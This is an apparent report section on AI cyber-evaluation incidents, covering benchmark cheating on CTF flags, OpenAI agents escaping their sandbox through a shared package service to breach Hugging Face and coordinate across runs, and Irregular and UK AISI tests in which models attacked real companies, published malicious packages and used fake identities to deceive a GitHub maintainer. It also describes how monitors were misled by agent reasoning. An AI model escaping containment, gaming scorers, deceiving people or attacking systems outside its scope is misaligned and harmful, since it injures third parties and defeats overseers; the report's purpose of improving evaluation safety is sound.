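Of these remedies, only transcript review can detect unearned flags obtained by any route, including one nobody anticipated, but it also takes the most work. Kouremetis and colleagues used an AI model to judge each of their 1,518 transcripts and a simpler program to search them for suspicious actions. The AI model then reviewed the cases where the two results differed, and a person settled any that remained unresolved.

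They added the later stages because the AI judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. This was a serious weakness because the average transcript in their study had about 111 messages. Longer tests, such as those on Zero Energy, will make the problem worse.

CAISI's reviewers were much more reliable when they could compare a transcript with the intended solution. But an agent might find a file of solutions, or the file might end up in a model's training data, so CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share such files only on request.

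Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI checks transcripts by hand before publishing its results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, those results include no successful cheating.

This checking takes time that evaluators may not have before a model's release. In the worst case, AISI says, cheating can invalidate an evaluation. As an example, it cites tests of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Cheating significantly affected those tests.

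## OpenAI's evaluation environment and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Reading transcripts after a test can help correct the score, but it doesn't help anyone whose systems the agents attacked during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test used flaws in a shared internal package service to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for material for their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

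An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

### ExploitGym and its two checks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real flaws that developers have since fixed. 520 of the tasks involve ordinary programs, 193 involve the Linux kernel, and 185 involve V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

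An agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, which may do no more than crash the program. The agent has to use these to build an attack that runs code with powers it isn't supposed to have.

In *ExploitGym*, the agent works in one container and attacks a target in another. The target holds a newly generated flag that only a successful attack should be able to reach. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent submits the correct flag and a second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges that the attack used the specified flaw.

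The second check makes a large difference. In the benchmark's published results, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but succeeded on only 120 tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and succeeded on 157. When a captured flag didn't count as a success, the agent had usually found a more useful flaw close to the one it was given. The judging seems fairly reliable. When researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand, one AI judge matched all 58 labels and another matched 56.

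According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the benchmark checked only the flag. The agents didn't know this, and some expected a second check because they had read the published paper after reaching the internet. Most already had correct flags, because the benchmark's public code made them easy to work out. Pimenidis had warned organisers in 2005 about predictable flags, and generating a new flag for every run doesn't help if the agent can calculate it.

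*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The two organisations concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could get it to accept these flags. The intrusion could not have raised the agents' scores.

As in the o1 test, tasks that agents couldn't solve made matters worse. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join in.

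The benchmark's creators say that some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit, but the 198 unanswered tasks aren't a reliable count of those, because some of the 198 may just be very hard. OpenAI's scoring accepted any correct flag, so some of the other 700 tasks may also be impossible to solve in the intended way.

### The environment as OpenAI designed it

OpenAI's design had three main parts:

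1. Each run had its own container, with a command line and other tools.
2. Network rules, enforced outside the container, controlled what the agent could reach. ExploitGym runs had no direct access to the internet.
3. A package service let agents install software anyway. OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog. It downloaded packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from the internet, kept copies and passed them on to the agents.

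ExploitGym had used a simpler arrangement in its own experiments, a filter that let agents connect only to a short list of sites for packages and tools. OpenAI's design looks stricter, since its agents couldn't contact even those sites directly. But it gave them much more to attack than a simple filter would, because Artifactory is a large program with user accounts, storage and administrators' controls.

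OpenAI was right to enforce its network rules outside the container. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines running their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent got out through Artifactory instead.

The package service was part of both the front end and the back end. Agents were supposed to use it, but it also had the internet connection they lacked and stored software that the evaluation relied on, including images for target containers. In July an agent replaced one of these images with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any run loaded the replacement, but the agent would have controlled any target started from it without having to solve the task.

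A CTF's submission page also lets players send data to the back end, but it only has to accept a short string, whereas Artifactory had to handle complicated requests from agents whose job was to find flaws in software.

Many runs also used the same credential for Artifactory, the package service. Their containers kept their files and processes apart, but the shared account let agents leave messages there for agents in other runs to read. At first this didn't require any hacking. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it needed for its task but couldn't get. Other agents later found such notes and replied. For the week of 7 to 13 July, METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages.

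If a hundred runs share one credential, responders can't tell from it which run to stop. Sharing also spoils the measurement, because agents that exchange answers are not making independent attempts.

### Warnings and decisions

An internal team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, and had also seen agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's responders then had several chances to stop the tests:

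| Date | What OpenAI learned | What responders decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told JFrog about the flaw |
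| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory | Responders stopped the active ExploitGym runs and began disabling the test |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | They contacted Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym completely and cut the research containers off from Artifactory |
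| 21 July | The two companies had established that they were investigating the same incident | OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement |

The June decision is the hardest to defend. The responders had already worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The agents were supposed to attack their assigned targets, which did not include the research network. An agent leaving its scope is a good reason to stop a test, even if nobody yet knows how serious the problem is. OpenAI has not explained the on-call staff's reasoning, though perhaps a scan seemed normal during a hacking test.

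In July the responders repaired the faults they had found. The June responders had already identified the message board, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know about it or didn't understand its importance, so they restarted the tests without dealing with the cooperation between runs. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website again. Later that day they set up a new message board, this time without the shared credential.

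The response on 19 July was better but still slow against this kind of opponent. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

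OpenAI learned about the outside victim partly by chance. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to request that it revoke the credentials OpenAI had found. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already revoked them in response to the same attack. The main intrusion had ended a week earlier.

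Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls OpenAI's failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". His strongest point is that OpenAI knew the agents were attacking Artifactory well before they entered Hugging Face. After 7 July, the agents used new flaws to attack the same service.

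### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research container system. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the cluster. Taking over one service should therefore not be enough for an agent to open a route to the internet. OpenAI also repeatedly tests these boundaries with its own models.

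The old rules already blocked high-risk runs from connecting directly to the internet. The new rules also block indirect access through other services, except that some runs can use a cached web service when their work requires it.

OpenAI describes its new network controls in detail but has published less about credentials. It stopped giving new runs the shared credential when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July, and later revoked or replaced credentials that the agents had obtained. It says little about how individual runs will authenticate to any services they still share. IANS recommends giving agents short-lived credentials with as few permissions as possible. Separate credentials for each run would also help responders trace an alert to its source.

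The new rules for incident response specify more clearly which teams must respond, who can pause a test and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI is setting escalation rules for behaviours that now include unauthorised communication between runs. AI monitors also read the agents' written reasoning and actions, and page staff if they find something serious. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

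OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI developed and tested these monitors knowing what the agents had done, and an unfamiliar attack might be harder to recognise. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if staff had again decided to let the run continue. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the monitors because it makes stopping the run the default.

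### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents and, Forlini reports, did not respond to a question about them. ExploitGym supplies standard instructions, but evaluators can change them, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI clearly told the agents which systems were in scope. This gap is significant because Kouremetis and colleagues found that even a plain rule reduced cheating on Cybench.

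Forlini also found OpenAI's write-up less technical than Hugging Face's write-up from July, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI left unnamed one of the outside services where its agents had used somebody's account.

METR and Redwood had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore doesn't cover the warnings in May and June, the decision to resume testing or the response on 19 July. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of those events, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing what its staff did. More may come out through the courts or state governments. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

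### One vulnerable product, or one service for every run?

On one reading, Artifactory was the weak part of an otherwise reasonable design. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) stresses how quickly the company fixed them and argues that the speed of such repairs is now the leading factor in security. Artifactory also had problems outside OpenAI. In September, Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), a Canadian government notice, warned that attackers were reportedly exploiting a flaw in the product.

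These flaws don't explain the events of early July very well, although quick repairs certainly help and the ExploitGym agents might have stayed inside if the flaws hadn't existed. OpenAI had closed the route its responders found, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service started. On 13 July they took control of the service again through another unknown flaw. Few large programs would be safe from as much searching as the agents did. JFrog says the whole chain of events took three million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models), or about 340 years on a single chip.

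Like Artifactory, OpenAI's shared web-browsing service had caused trouble. In May, agents on an unrelated task had used it to write to Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials. The first message board did not depend on any flaw in Artifactory.

The other reading is that OpenAI's mistake was to let all these runs depend on one service with its own internet connection. Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to take over their package service. If each has a separate copy with no internet connection, on average one agent takes over its own copy, which leads nowhere. If they all share one copy, the chance that at least one succeeds is

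1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

and that agent can then tell the other 999 what it found.

This reading seems stronger. Any sandbox depends on some product that may have an unknown flaw, so evaluators should ask what an agent would gain by finding it. A flaw in Artifactory gave the agents internet access, a way to cooperate and possibly control of their targets. OpenAI's repairs also support this reading, since the company didn't just install JFrog's fixes and carry on.

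A thousand separate copies of a service use more storage and take more work to maintain than one shared copy, and a copy without internet access can supply only the packages loaded in advance. An agent might fail because it lacks an unusual tool, and the test would then underestimate its ability. Evaluators could reduce this problem by loading a large standard collection and adding packages between runs, after a person has checked the requests.

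OpenAI still uses at least one shared service, the cached web service. An attacker who took over that service might again gain an internet connection, depending largely on whether the independent network controls around it still worked. OpenAI's repeated tests should include this kind of failure.

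## Tests that reached real systems: Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, summer 2026

OpenAI's agents had to take over a service to reach the internet. In two other groups of tests that came to light that summer, the agents already had a connection. It was open by mistake in the tests built by Irregular, while the evaluators at AISI had opened it on purpose.

### A fictional company with a real address

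Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, all in CTF tasks from Irregular. The prompts told the models that their surroundings were a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company had noticed the open connection.

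In one task, the model had to help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name, but their checks missed a little-known real domain that matched it. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the instructions gave the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching that target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. The model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records.

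The iCTF organisers had made the same mistake with Softerror.com in 2008, but their game ran on a closed network and a team asked before attacking. Opus 4.7 had an open connection, and it had nobody to ask because the test was automated.

The other two incidents did not depend on a shared name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its simulated target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's web application.

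### Who was affected

OpenAI and Meta had also used Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. A week later, Meta announced that its model had hacked another company (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Judging by the title of Meta's post, the model was Muse Spark 1.1.

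| Developer | Model | Outside systems it reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | The company whose name matched the fictional target |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its package, and more of one security company's infrastructure |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | An unrelated company's web application |
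| OpenAI | Not named | A website whose domain matched the fictional target |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Another company's service |

The developers have not named any of the outside organisations. Irregular says models from several customers attacked the real domain, so OpenAI's model probably attacked the same site as Opus 4.7. Cyber Security News' *Meta AI Model Gained Internet Access and Hacked Another Organization’s Network* attributes Meta's case to a similar error, a misconfiguration that left the model with internet access, but does not identify the target.

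Irregular says all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single scenario. That fits the shared name but not everything Anthropic reported, because Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario, though all three involved the open connection. Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

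In August, Anthropic also found the Opus 4.6 incident from January 2026 and added it to its own list. The incident was in a set of transcripts that its July search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 transcripts would have a 90% chance of finding no incidents. Trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox would have exposed the mistake immediately.

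### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by testing seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work more like a human attacker, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests.

The agents had to get through three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. It did not explain what the agents could and could not do on the internet.

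On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, says that staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then found 19 actions outside the scope, in 10 of the 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the scope | Actions |
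| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It submitted the code and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to persuade real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

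A maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents reused accounts it had set up. In its one offending run, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The set-up didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

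### Limits in the network and limits in words

A limit written in a prompt works only if the agent recognises that it applies and then obeys it. A network block doesn't depend on either, as long as the evaluators have set it up properly and the agent can't break it.

The prompts for Irregular's tests stated that the model had no internet access. This was a false description of the network, not a limit on what the model was allowed to do. Such a description can be worse than none, because an agent that believes it has no internet access can conclude that any website it finds with its target's name must belong to the exercise.

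Evaluators still have reasons to want a live internet connection. Irregular argues that a test without one can be less realistic, because real attackers rely on the internet, and so less useful for judging the risk after release.

A list of approved sites is a compromise, but an agent can do damage on some useful sites. GitHub supplies many of the tools an agent may need and also hosts the project that Mythos 5 attacked. A filter that allows all of GitHub lets agents reach both the tools and the project, so evaluators would have to let agents download from the site but not post to it, or give them copies of the tools.

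Testers can also simulate the internet. In a September test of GPT-6 Astra, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI used language models to simulate everything the agent tried to reach. Nothing the agent did could affect a real person, but an agent may notice that the responses are invented.

### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied why Mythos 5 attacked the GitHub project. They replayed the run from the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the full study.

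An agent on a long task can't process its whole history at once, so the testing software periodically replaces the history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues first removed misleading words from that summary, such as "persona" for the maintainer, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another language model made up the responses to its commands. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

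They also stopped to ask the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was in scope. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts.

Järviniemi and colleagues then kept the 16 clarifications in the summary and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. The model usually stopped when told to, although telling it that its target was real had made no difference. With only 25 runs, the true rate of continuing could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

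The replay began with an attack already under way, so it tested whether the model would abandon a plan, which may be harder than not starting one. Evaluators also normally put such an order in the original prompt, where a model might take more notice of it.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The other six frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between words and actions.

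When Mythos 5 said the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. Another was that a proper CTF would never send players to attack a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the game. That argument assumes the evaluators wanted the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" because the errors always gave the model a reason to carry on.

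### A hundred invented scenarios

The institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the GitHub attack was a one-off. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the scope.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
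| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Some of the low scores are more reassuring than others. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have gone further with a higher limit.

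GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated. It was still acting outside its instructions, but it might behave differently if it thought the target was real.

The newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was a test of their conduct, and a model that suspects this may behave well only for the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the newer models' improvement. AISI's figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

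Anthropic's simulations suggest that task design also matters a lot. In a CTF task that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did similar things about 30% of the time, far more often than in the institute's scenarios.

### Unclear instructions or bad conduct?

AISI accepts that its instructions contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. However, agents sometimes left the scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

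The case for blaming the set-up looked stronger at Irregular, where the prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope and gave wrong information about the internet. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Part of the reason was an experiment on the PyPI run. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from that run one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to take an output as a sign of a real system than the model had been during the attack. Anthropic also edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real, as AISI later did with the GitHub run. The edits made little difference to the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

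By contrast, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable from the test network and shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Unclear instructions therefore explain a good deal of Opus 4.7's behaviour, but much less of Mythos 5's.

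The internal research model stopped its attack once it had identified the target as real, which at first made it look like the best behaved of the three. That may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

AISI's August figures also suggest that the models' own conduct was a factor. Under the same general conditions, Mythos 5 left the scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The comparison is imperfect because later agents found and used what earlier ones had left on GitHub, and the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly among the models. Still, the prompt named the networks in scope, and it is hard to see how any reasonable reading of it would permit inventing people to deceive a stranger.

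Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5's actions in nine runs affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

The network is still just as important. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, and that seems right whichever model was running. Evaluators test unreleased models because they don't yet know how they will behave, so they can't rely on the models' good behaviour to contain the test.

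### What the evaluators changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices the company has asked all outside organisations to adopt if they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, a hacking test should run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and confirm that the task is solvable.

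Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about what the model can reach. The institute's replay supports this advice, since 16 statements of fact failed to stop Mythos 5 and an instruction usually stopped it.

A monitor should also follow each run and end it if the agent leaves its scope. This is hard because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to act like an attacker, and Irregular says that existing tools flag most of its legitimate work. The agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. A rule that ends the run at the first connection to an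 unapproved address does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

Agents also need a way to abort a task. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its own. OpenAI said in August that it would review when outside testers should stop a run and how they handle isolation, monitoring and credentials.

AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cyber ranges, along with extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

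Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after engineers build the test. A simpler precaution is to use domain endings such as ".test" and ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register domains under them. But a reserved ending makes the target look less realistic, and an agent with internet access could still search for the fictional company's name and find a real business that shares it.

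Irregular has also promised a white paper on running such tests safely, including when models should have internet access, and OpenAI has said it will contribute.
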